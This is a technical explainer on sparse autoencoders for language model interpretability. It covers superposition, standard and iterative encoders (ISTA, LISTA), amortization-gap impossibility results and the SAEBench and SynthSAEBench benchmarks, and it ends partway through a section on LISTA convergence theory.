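# Iterative, unrolled and deeper encoders for sparse autoencoders

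## Sparse autoencoders and the job of the encoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to describe that activity in terms a person can read. Its encoder turns a vector of internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Ideally, each nonzero number marks one recognisable property of the input, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a picture. The usual encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, and since 2024 several groups have tried to replace it with something stronger.

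### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called the activation x, for every token (a word or part of a word). The activation has d entries, where d is several hundred in a small model and many thousands in a large one. Interpreting these entries, or neurons, one at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

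The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more features (properties of the input) than its activation has dimensions, so a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to its own neuron. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) points out that exponentially more fit if small overlaps are acceptable. The overlaps cause interference, which stays tolerable while few features are active at once.

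If features are directions, activations should add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran a small test of this on a vision model. They added the activation for a picture of an elephant to the activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum came close to the activation for a picture containing both. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave the same result, and ten further examples beat a baseline. That is thin evidence for a general claim, but most work on sparse autoencoders starts from the same assumption, in the form

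x = Dz + noise.

Here D is the dictionary, a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, the direction for one feature, and z is the sparse code, a vector of m strengths that are mostly zero. Because m is larger than d, the equation has infinitely many solutions. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and three atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) can be written as the first two atoms at strength 1 each, as the diagonal alone at strength 1.41, or as a mixture of all three. The sparsest code uses only the diagonal, but choosing it relies on an assumption about how the network works. If the network had the first two features active, that choice is wrong, and the activation alone would not reveal the mistake.

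### The standard design

The standard sparse autoencoder consists of two equations and a loss:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder has a weight matrix W with m rows, one for each latent, a bias vector b, and a simple nonlinear function f. A latent is one coordinate of the code together with its atom, and it may or may not correspond to a feature of the model. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, ‖z‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute values in the code. It replaces the number of nonzero entries, which gradient descent can't minimize because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Most implementations also add a bias to the decoder's output and hold every atom at length 1. Without that constraint, training could shrink the penalty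 without changing the reconstruction, by halving the code and doubling the length of every atom.

Designs differ mainly in the rule f. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The penalty used with it also pulls every active value towards zero, so the code understates how strongly features are present, which is called shrinkage. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ, keeps values above θ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes this as v·H(v − θ), where H is a step from 0 to 1. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) avoided shrinkage by training this version with a direct penalty on the number of active latents and an artificial gradient for the step.

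TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the Bk largest values across a batch of B activations, so a complicated activation can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed global threshold replaces the selection across the batch. Otherwise, the code for one activation would depend on which others were in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

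All four rules use one dot product per latent, between x and a row of W. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent fires whenever x lies on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other latents. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes these regions as half-spaces. TopK makes the latents compete, but only by ranking the same dot products.

### Two jobs, and which one the encoder does

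Training a sparse autoencoder combines two problems that the older field of sparse coding treats separately. Klindt and colleagues write them as alternating steps. In sparse inference the dictionary is fixed, and the task is to find for each activation the code that minimises

ℓ(x, z) = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Dictionary learning keeps the codes fixed and adjusts D, whose atoms have length 1, to reduce the total reconstruction error.

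The encoder does only the first job. Someone who deletes W and b after training still has the complete dictionary and can find codes for new activations by any other method. O'Neill and colleagues designed their experiments around this separation, comparing encoders when the true codes were given, when the true dictionary was given, and when neither was.

The encoder influences the dictionary through the codes. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to atom j is −2zⱼ(x − Dz), so the error term moves an atom only on activations where its latent is nonzero, and in proportion to that latent's value. An encoder that repeatedly activates the wrong latent will gradually train the wrong atom. Better inference might therefore help both during training and afterwards on a finished dictionary, and the two effects need to be tested separately.

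Sparse inference can be per-sample or amortized. Per-sample inference solves the minimisation separately for each activation. Finding the code with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard in general, so practical methods either use the ‖z‖₁ penalty, which makes the problem convex for a fixed dictionary, or pick atoms greedily, one at a time. Amortized inference trains a single function that maps any activation to a code. After training, each new activation needs only one pass through that function. The one-layer encoder and a deeper network in the same role are both amortized methods.

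Using a fast encoder introduces an amortization gap, which is the average over activations of the difference between ℓ(x, encoder's code) and the lowest ℓ(x, z) that any code achieves with the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only when the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code, meaning one with the lowest ℓ, for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-layer encoder cannot do this in general. In the two-dimensional example above, an encoder with no gap would return the diagonal even if the network had used the other two atoms.

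Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996, using per-sample inference. They studied natural images, and the learned atoms resembled small wavelets. Researchers later applied sparse coding to word embeddings and, by 2021, to the language model BERT. Interpretability work from 2023 onwards turned to the one-layer encoder, mainly because it needed less computation. Per-sample inference has to run on every activation at every training step, and again whenever someone uses the dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a one-layer encoder to decompose a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. By 2024 Gao and colleagues were training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

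### How researchers judge an encoder

Any autoencoder reconstructs better if it may use more latents, so comparisons need equal L0, the average number of nonzero latents per activation. The basic measure of reconstruction is variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as with the original activation, and 0 means that it predicts as badly as with the activation set to zero.

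Synthetic activations are built from known features, so learned features and codes can be compared directly with the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average similarity between learned and true items under the best one-to-one matching. Papers differ in which items they compare. O'Neill and colleagues correlate inferred codes with true codes, and separately compare learned atoms with true atoms. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses only the cosine similarity between atoms, so its MCC measures the quality of the dictionary but does not directly measure the encoder's. It evaluates the encoder with the F1 score, which treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

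The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers evaluate its sparse autoencoders indirectly. Sparse probing takes a labelled concept, such as the profession in a short biography, picks the one or few latents that best separate positive from negative examples, and tests how accurately a simple classifier can identify the concept from those latents alone. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples and then uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. Researchers also count dead latents, which never or almost never fire, as wasted capacity.

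Sparsity encourages feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role. Every pig is a mammal, so if a code has a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent, both should fire on each pig. If the second latent instead represents "mammals except pigs", only one fires, which makes the code sparser. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest because other latents have taken over its role there. To measure absorption, they use a supervised classifier to find the direction for a first letter, then calculate the share of the autoencoder's representation of that letter that comes from latents other than the main ones.

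Probing and absorption scores measure what information a latent carries, but not whether the model responds to it, so researchers test this with interventions. In RAVEL, the researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and lets the model continue. With a good set of latents, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The final score averages the success of the intended change (cause) and the absence of side effects (isolation).

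### SAEBench and SynthSAEBench

SAEBench is the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders trained on language models. It has eight evaluations: reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, the removal of hazardous biology knowledge, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR and TPP delete small groups of latents to see how cleanly a concept disappears. Karvonen and colleagues released the suite with more than 200 autoencoders, which have 4,000 to 65,000 latents and cover seven designs, all with one-layer encoders or close variants. They trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B, two small open models.

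Some of its scores are much more reliable than others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the evaluations five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

| Evaluation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, newer version with 113 datasets | 0.004 |
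| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, original version with 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.075 |

SCR and TPP did worst. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, as if training made the autoencoder worse, and Chanin advises against using either. Even the better measures were poor at telling similar autoencoders apart. Across four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures showed differences that could be distinguished from noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. So a small lead on a single SAEBench score is weak evidence for a new encoder.

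SynthSAEBench tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations whose true features are known, unlike those of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations of 768 dimensions as weighted sums of 16,384 feature directions, of which 34 are active on average. Some features are common and most are rare, as in natural language, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature can fire only if its parent does. The recommended autoencoder deliberately has only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Since the activations really are sums of sparse directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. A design that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing doesn't establish that a design will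 work there.

The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. Logistic regression detects a feature the same way as one row of a one-layer encoder, with a dot product and a threshold. At this degree of overlap, most of the shortfall in detecting features therefore seems to come from what unsupervised training finds rather than from the encoder's architecture.

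Both benchmarks also show why reconstruction cannot be the only test. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could keep one atom for every possible activation, reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1, and explain nothing. The Matryoshka autoencoder is a practical example. It has an ordinary one-layer encoder, but its loss makes the first few latents, then the first few hundred, and so on, each reconstruct the activation on their own. On Gemma-2-2B it reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK at the same L0, but did best on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL over the usual range of L0. On SynthSAEBench it again explained less variance but had the best MCC and F1. This matters more for stronger encoders, because per-sample inference is designed to minimise reconstruction error. It should therefore raise variance explained on almost any dictionary, including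 one whose atoms the model does not use.

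## What a one-layer encoder cannot compute

### Interference between atoms

The simplest one-layer encoder has tied weights, which means that the rows of W are the atoms themselves. Write dᵢ for atom i, with length 1. If x = Dz without noise, the dot product of atom i with the activation is

dᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ).

The first term is the value that the encoder should return. The sum is interference from the other active latents, each of which adds its strength times its overlap with atom i. For example, an atom with overlap 0.2 and strength 3 adds 0.6 to a latent that should be zero. Negative overlaps subtract instead, and can zero out a latent that should be active.

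An encoder can avoid some of this interference by using rows that differ from the atoms. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction in which a model represents a feature from the direction that reads it out. Feature j then interferes with latent i by wᵢ · dⱼ, where wᵢ is row i of W, so each row has to be nearly perpendicular to the other atoms, but the atoms may overlap with one another. In their illustration, the atoms for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a cat row perpendicular to the happy atom and a happy row perpendicular to the cat atom recover both features perfectly. This works for any d linearly independent atoms in d dimensions. With more atoms than dimensions, no choice of rows removes all the interference.

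### Three atoms in a plane

The earlier two-dimensional example is enough to show what goes wrong. Its atoms are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.707, 0.707), d₃ = (0, 1).

Suppose exactly one latent is active, with some strength a > 0. Every activation then lies on one of three rays from the origin, so each activation has only one correct code. For example, (1, 1) can only be d₂ at strength 1.414.

An encoder of the form ReLU(w · x + b) can easily compute the two outer latents. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the first latent's pre-activation is a on a·d₁, zero on a·d₂ and −a on a·d₃, and ReLU turns the negative value into zero. The row (−1, 1) works the same way for d₃.

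A one-layer ReLU encoder cannot compute the middle latent, which must equal a on a·d₂ and zero on all multiples of d₁ and d₃. The point a·d₂ is the midpoint of 1.414a·d₁ and 1.414a·d₃, so the value of w · x + b there is the average of its values at those two points. Both values must be zero or negative for ReLU to return zero. Their average is then also zero or negative, so the latent is zero on a·d₂ too. JumpReLU fails for the same reason, since the average of two values that don't exceed the threshold doesn't exceed it either. In higher dimensions, the argument applies to any atom that is a sum of positive multiples of other atoms.

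Training would produce a compromise. Suppose no strength exceeds 1. The row w = d₂ gives a dot product of at most 0.707 on the outer atoms, so a JumpReLU threshold of 0.707 keeps the latent at zero there. The latent then returns the right value when d₂ is stronger than 0.707 and zero otherwise. If every feature had strength exactly 1 when present, this encoder would make no mistakes. It makes mistakes when strengths vary, because a strong d₁ and a weak d₂ can give the same dot product.

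TopK with k = 1 and tied weights solves the whole problem. It starts from the same three dot products:

| Activation | d₁ · x | d₂ · x | d₃ · x | Code after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·d₁ | a | 0.707a | 0 | (a, 0, 0) |
| a·d₂ | 0.707a | a | 0.707a | (0, a, 0) |
| a·d₃ | 0 | 0.707a | a | (0, 0, a) |

The correct latent has the largest value whatever a is. TopK compares the latents with one another, so its cutoff scales with the activation, unlike a fixed threshold.

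This only determines which latents fire. If d₁ and d₂ are both active at strength 1, the activation is (1.707, 0.707) and the dot products are 1.707, 1.707 and 0.707. TopK with k = 2 keeps the right pair but returns 1.707 for each instead of 1, because it does not remove the interference from the values it keeps.

### No exact recovery of every sparse code

O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. They assume that a code z has m entries, that at most k of them are nonzero (with k at least 2), and that every such code can occur. The activation x = Dz has fewer than m dimensions but at least k log(m/k).

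They also require the dictionary to satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that D approximately preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that this makes the correct code unique and allows suitable algorithms to find it. Two codes with k active latents each differ in at most 2k places, so if D preserves the length of their difference, it cannot map both to the same activation. The theorem is that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity still has a nonzero amortization gap.

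The proof, for a ReLU encoder without a bias, compares the number of latents with the number of dimensions:

1. Take m codes with a single active feature each, one for every feature. On code i, latent i must read the correct value before the ReLU, and every other latent must read zero or less.
2. Add code i and code j. The sum has two active features, so it is also a permitted code.
3. The map before the ReLU is linear, so the readings add as well. Latent i now reads its correct value plus whatever it read on code j. The total must still be correct, so its reading on code j must have been exactly zero.
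4. Repeating this for every pair gives an m × m table of readings with nonzero values on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank m.
5. Every reading comes from an activation with only d entries, so the rank of the table cannot exceed d. Since d is smaller than m, this is a contradiction.

The third step rules out the method that worked for the outer latents in the plane. The row (1, −1) has an inner product of −1 with d₃, which is harmless as long as d₁ and d₃ never occur together. When they do, the −1 reduces the first latent's value. A bias doesn't help, because a latent that must return the correct value at every strength needs a bias of zero.

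Here, "amortization gap" means the encoder's failure to return the true code, which is slightly different from the difference in ℓ defined earlier. The two measures can disagree because the penalty λ‖z‖₁ shrinks the strengths in the lowest-ℓ code below their true values.

The theorem concerns the worst case. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that a one-layer ReLU autoencoder finds the right active features for most codes, if the codes are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary. The results can both hold, because an encoder that is slightly wrong on even one rare combination of features has a nonzero gap.

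### Explaining away

The second impossibility result concerns computing the probability that a feature is present. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, introduce it with the example of a lawn that may be wet from rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence for rain and has no direct connection to the sprinkler, but it still makes the sprinkler less likely, because rain would already account for the wet lawn. This effect is called explaining away, and it means that evidence for one feature counts for less once another active feature accounts for it.

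A one-layer encoder could give the roof a negative weight in the sprinkler's row, but that weight would be the same for every observation. Once the roof is wet enough to make rain certain, extra water on it should not change the estimate for the sprinkler, but a fixed negative weight would keep lowering that estimate.

The mathematics is short for two features. Suppose each is either absent or present at strength 1, independently of the other, and the activation contains Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. Let ρ = d₁ · d₂ be the overlap, π₂ the prior probability of feature 2, and t = d₂ · x − ½. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that feature 1 is present:

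constant + d₁ · x + log [ (1 − π₂ + π₂eᵗ⁻ᵖ) / (1 − π₂ + π₂eᵗ) ], where p in the exponent stands for ρ.

When the overlap is positive, the last term is close to zero if feature 2 is clearly absent and close to −ρ if it is clearly present. Correct inference therefore subtracts the interference from feature 2 only to the extent that feature 2 is present, but a single row of W can only subtract a fixed multiple of d₂ · x.

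Proposition 4.1 of Vafaii and colleagues covers any number of features under the same assumptions. If some other atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to atom i, no choice of weights w, bias b and scalar function f makes f(w · x + b) equal the probability of feature i for every x. In almost every dictionary, all the atoms meet this condition. The proof is based on the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest, which changes with x for the true log-odds but always lies along w for a function of w · x + b, however complicated f is.

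The proposition applies to every encoder that computes each latent from one projection and a fixed rule:

- ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, including Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.
- Gated encoders, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, if both decisions share the same weights.
- BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK encoders, once a fixed threshold has replaced the selection across the batch.

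TopK falls outside this class because whether one latent fires depends on the dot products of all the others. But TopK isn't exact, because the value of a latent that fires is still a single dot product. Vafaii and colleagues propose BeFOND, which has no encoder and uses repeated updates in which overlapping latents suppress one another.

In the two-feature formula, the correction that a fixed projection misses is never larger than the overlap. At an overlap of 0.1, it can lower a probability of 50% only to about 47.5%. The correction grows when the noise is smaller or when many overlapping features are active. Both impossibility results rule out exact answers, but they don't show how large the gap is on a real model's activations.

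### How many dimensions recovery needs

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to exactly recover every code with at most k of m features active. This guarantee depends on a well-behaved dictionary, such as one with random directions. The recovery method is nonlinear and chooses the code with the smallest ‖z‖₁ among all codes that reproduce x.

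Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a linear readout needs. They require each reading wᵢ · x to be within ε of the true strength, for every code with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. About k² log m dimensions suffice. In the worst case, the interference from the k active features all has the same sign, so no overlap may exceed ε/k. The largest overlap among m random directions in d dimensions is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives d ≈ k² log m / ε².

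They also prove that d cannot be much smaller, with a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Like O'Neill and colleagues, they use the rank of the table of readings. A table with values near 1 on the diagonal and small values elsewhere must have a high rank, but the rank here is at most d. If d is too small, some latent must receive sizeable interference from many features, and enough of that interference has the same sign for its sum to exceed the tolerance.

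The lower bound also applies to the standard encoder. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not change the order of the dot products, so if a ReLU latent fires exactly when its feature is present, a threshold on the dot product also detects that feature exactly. Garg and colleagues obtain the same lower bound for such encoders when features are either on or off and k is below √m.

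Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with one million features, of which 100 are active at once. Nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. Garg and colleagues do not give this example. The numbers come from putting k = 100 and m = 1,000,000 into the two formulas, with natural logarithms and all unknown constants set to 1, so they are rough orders of magnitude. The linear figure is also doubtful because the lower bound holds only for tolerances above k^1.5 · √(5/m), which is 2.24 here, more than the whole range of permitted strengths.

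The quadratic cost also belongs to the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead for success with high probability on one set of active features when the atoms point in random directions. The interference terms then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with √k instead of k. Without noise,

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

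dimensions are enough to keep all m readings within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. The worst-case estimate k² log m / ε² comes to roughly 550,000 at the same tolerance. Even the smaller number is well above the 4,096 dimensions of a typical transformer, because all million readings have to be right at once.

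If a few mistakes are allowed, a one-layer encoder can do well in an idealised case with far fewer than 20,000 dimensions. With 100 random atoms active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference on any latent is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.16. A tied encoder with a threshold of 0.75 would then miss about five of the 100 active features and wrongly activate about one of the 999,900 others. Real features are harder, because they vary in strength and related features overlap more than random directions do.

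Overlap between related features can sometimes be useful. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which tend to occur together, so their interference can help an encoder detect both. The encoder has to recover "Christmas in July" without that help. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue more generally that the amortization gap can be small on familiar data and widen when features appear in new combinations. A trained encoder can adapt to interference common in its training data, while per-sample inference uses only the activation and the dictionary.

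These bounds all assume the dictionary is known. Klindt and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a neural network, where the atoms have to be learned from the activations.

Vompa also compared encoders on real activations, training a new dictionary with each and allowing 32 latents per activation. On CLIP, a vision model, TopK explained 70.0% of the variance. Iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly corrects the code using the residual and keeps the 32 largest values, explained 75.8% with 16 rounds. Matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time, explained 76.2%.

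On the language model Qwen3-4B, all three explained 99.9%, but replacing the activation with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.100 for TopK, 0.132 for 16 rounds of hard thresholding and 0.041 for matching pursuit. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to a few extremely large coefficients in the language model's codes, which a greedy method can subtract first. These numbers do not isolate the amortization gap, because the dictionaries differ as well as the encoders. Still, one iterative encoder did worse than the one-layer encoder here, even though it reconstructed the activations about equally well.

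## Soft-thresholding iterations and learned ISTA

An iterative encoder estimates the code z, compares the reconstruction Dz with the activation, and revises the estimate. The standard iterative method for the ‖z‖₁ penalty is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). It repeats one short computation, and the usual one-layer encoder is its first step. Learned ISTA (LISTA) keeps only a few steps and trains their weights.

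### A gradient step and a threshold

For a fixed dictionary, ISTA minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The factor ½ only tidies the gradient. The lowest point is the same as for the earlier objective ℓ with λ twice as large.

The first term is smooth, and its gradient with respect to z is −Dᵀ(x − Dz). A gradient step of size η therefore moves the code to

u = z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz).

The vector Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains the dot product of every atom with the residual, so a latent rises if its atom points towards what is still unexplained. For atoms of length 1 and a step of size 1, entry i of u is

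dᵢ · x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ).

This is the one-layer reading minus the interference from the other latents, estimated from the current code. The subtraction includes interference only from latents active in that code, a restriction that a single row of W cannot implement.

The penalty has a kink at zero, so ISTA handles it separately. For each latent, it finds the value v that minimises ½(v − uᵢ)² + ηλ|v|. For positive v, the derivative is v − uᵢ + ηλ, so the minimum is at v = uᵢ − ηλ, provided uᵢ > ηλ. By symmetry, the minimum is at v = uᵢ + ηλ when uᵢ < −ηλ, and at zero when |uᵢ| ≤ ηλ. This rule, called soft-thresholding, moves each value towards zero by up to ηλ without crossing zero. Sparse autoencoders normally allow only nonnegative codes, for which the rule becomes ReLU(u − ηλ).

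The step size η depends on the greatest curvature of the squared error, which is L, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. With η = 1/L, each ISTA step minimises a simpler function that equals the objective at the current code and is never below it elsewhere, so the objective never increases.

Wide dictionaries require small steps. If all atoms have length 1, the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to m, and at most d of them are nonzero, so L is at least m/d. For 65,536 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, L is at least 28, so the step size 1/L is at most about 0.035.

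### The one-layer encoder as a single step

Starting from z = 0, the residual is x itself, and the first step gives

z = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ).

This is a one-layer encoder with W = ηDᵀ and every bias equal to −ηλ. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) uses this to derive the standard designs from sparse coding. It takes one step of size 1 from zero, then replaces the fixed matrix Dᵀ and the fixed bias with trainable ones, so training can partly compensate for stopping after one step.

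Other thresholding rules come from other penalties. The general method is the proximal gradient method, which takes a gradient step on the error and then finds the best compromise between staying near the result and reducing the penalty. Zhu and colleagues prove these three cases for nonnegative codes and a step of size 1:

| Penalty or constraint | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| λ times the sum of the entries | ReLU after subtracting λ |
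| λ times the number of nonzero entries | JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) |
| At most k nonzero entries | TopK |

The second row follows because keeping a value u adds λ to the loss, while setting it to zero adds u²/2. Keeping it therefore gives a lower loss when u exceeds √(2λ). Shrinking a kept value would not reduce the loss, so JumpReLU leaves it unchanged.

The derivation explains the form of these encoders but doesn't make a trained encoder equivalent to sparse coding, since nothing forces the learned W to stay close to Dᵀ. A step of size 1 is larger than 1/L for every dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, so repeating it may not converge. Zhu and colleagues mention that encoders with several steps could use more computation to produce more accurate codes, but leave them to future work. Instead, they use the framework to drop the nonnegativity constraint, so that one latent can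 represent opposites such as male and female with positive and negative values. The iterative hard thresholding in Vompa's comparison is a multi-step method related to TopK.

### Forty-three steps for three atoms

The three atoms in the plane show why a few plain ISTA steps may not be enough. Here L is 2, so the step size is ½. Let x = d₂, whose correct code is (0, 1, 0), and let λ = 0.1, so each step subtracts 0.05.

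The first step halves the three dot products (0.707, 1, 0.707) and subtracts the threshold, leaving all three latents active. The code then changes as follows:

| Step | z₁ and z₃ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.238 | 0.543 |
| 20 | 0.164 | 0.647 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
| 43 | 0 | 0.885 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.900 |

The two wrong latents, those of the outer atoms d₁ and d₃, fall by only about 0.0073 per step. Since d₁ + d₃ = 1.414d₂, replacing the outer atoms with the middle one changes neither the reconstruction nor the squared error, so only the penalty favours it. From the first step until the outer latents reach zero, the residual stays at 0.085 in both coordinates. At each step it raises each outer latent by 0.0427 and the threshold subtracts 0.05, which gives the net decrease of 0.0073.

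A smaller λ makes the answer more accurate but slows convergence. With λ = 0.01, the final strength is 0.99 instead of 0.9, but the wrong latents take roughly 480 steps to reach zero.

FISTA, the accelerated form of ISTA, adds momentum by taking each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t steps, the objective is at most a constant divided by t² above its minimum, compared with a constant divided by t for ISTA. The locally competitive algorithm reaches the same minimum with a continuous process modelled on neurons. Each latent's input is the dot product of its atom with x, and active latents inhibit those with overlapping atoms.

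### From ISTA to LISTA

Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced LISTA in 2010. They started from the fact that an ISTA step has the form of a neural network layer. For nonnegative codes, collecting the terms gives

z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = ReLU(Wx + Sz⁽ᵗ⁾ − θ), with W = Dᵀ/L, S = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L.

Repeating it K times produces a recurrent network, one that applies the same weights at each step. LISTA fixes K in advance, treats the K steps as K layers, and trains the weights:

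z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ᵗ⁾x + S⁽ᵗ⁾z⁽ᵗ⁾ − θ⁽ᵗ⁾).

All layers can share W, S and θ, as in ISTA, or each can have its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, train a separate set for each layer. They report that on new data from the training distribution, networks with 10 to 20 layers usually match ISTA's accuracy in 10 to 100 times fewer steps.

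Every layer receives x again, unlike in an ordinary feedforward network. The threshold in the previous layer may have removed a weak feature from the code, and a later layer could not recover it from the code alone. A layer also needs x to calculate the residual.

Two such layers solve the three-atom problem exactly. The first computes the outer latents:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The second keeps them and computes the middle latent from the input and the first layer's result:

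z₂ = 1.414 · ReLU(x₁ − z₁).

For the input a·d₁, the first layer computes z₁ = a, which accounts for all of x₁, so z₂ is zero. For a·d₂, both outer latents are zero and z₂ = 1.414 × 0.707a = a. For a·d₃, x₁ is zero and so is z₂. In LISTA's notation, the subtraction is a single negative entry in S, linking latent 1 to latent 2.

The same layers return the right strengths when d₁ and d₂ are both active. For x = (1.707, 0.707), they give z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1, whereas TopK gave 1.707 for both. If d₁ and d₃ are active at equal strength, the network uses only d₂ in its code, as would any encoder that returns the sparsest code.

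### What the convergence theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues first asked what the weights of a successful LISTA network must look like. They assumed noiseless activations x = Dz, a known dictionary, and a network whose output approaches the true code as layers are added, uniformly over all codes with at most s active latents (s at least 2) and bounded strengths. If the matrices S⁽ᵗ⁾ also stay bounded, two things must happen:

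θ⁽ᵗ⁾ → 0 and S⁽ᵗ⁾ − (I − W⁽ᵗ⁾D) → 0.

*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) gives a short proof of the first result. Doubling a code doubles every linear term in the layer but not the threshold, so the outputs for the original and doubled codes can both be correct in the limit only if the threshold goes to zero. ISTA keeps its threshold constant, which is why its answer in the example stopped at 0.9.

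The second result, known as weight coupling, has a similar explanation. Once the network has found the true code, the next layer must leave it unchanged. Its input is then W⁽ᵗ⁾Dz + S⁽ᵗ⁾z, and this can equal z for every sparse code only if S⁽ᵗ⁾ = I − W⁽ᵗ⁾D. Substituting this into the layer gives

z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵗ⁾ + W⁽ᵗ⁾(x − Dz⁽ᵗ⁾) − θ⁽ᵗ⁾).

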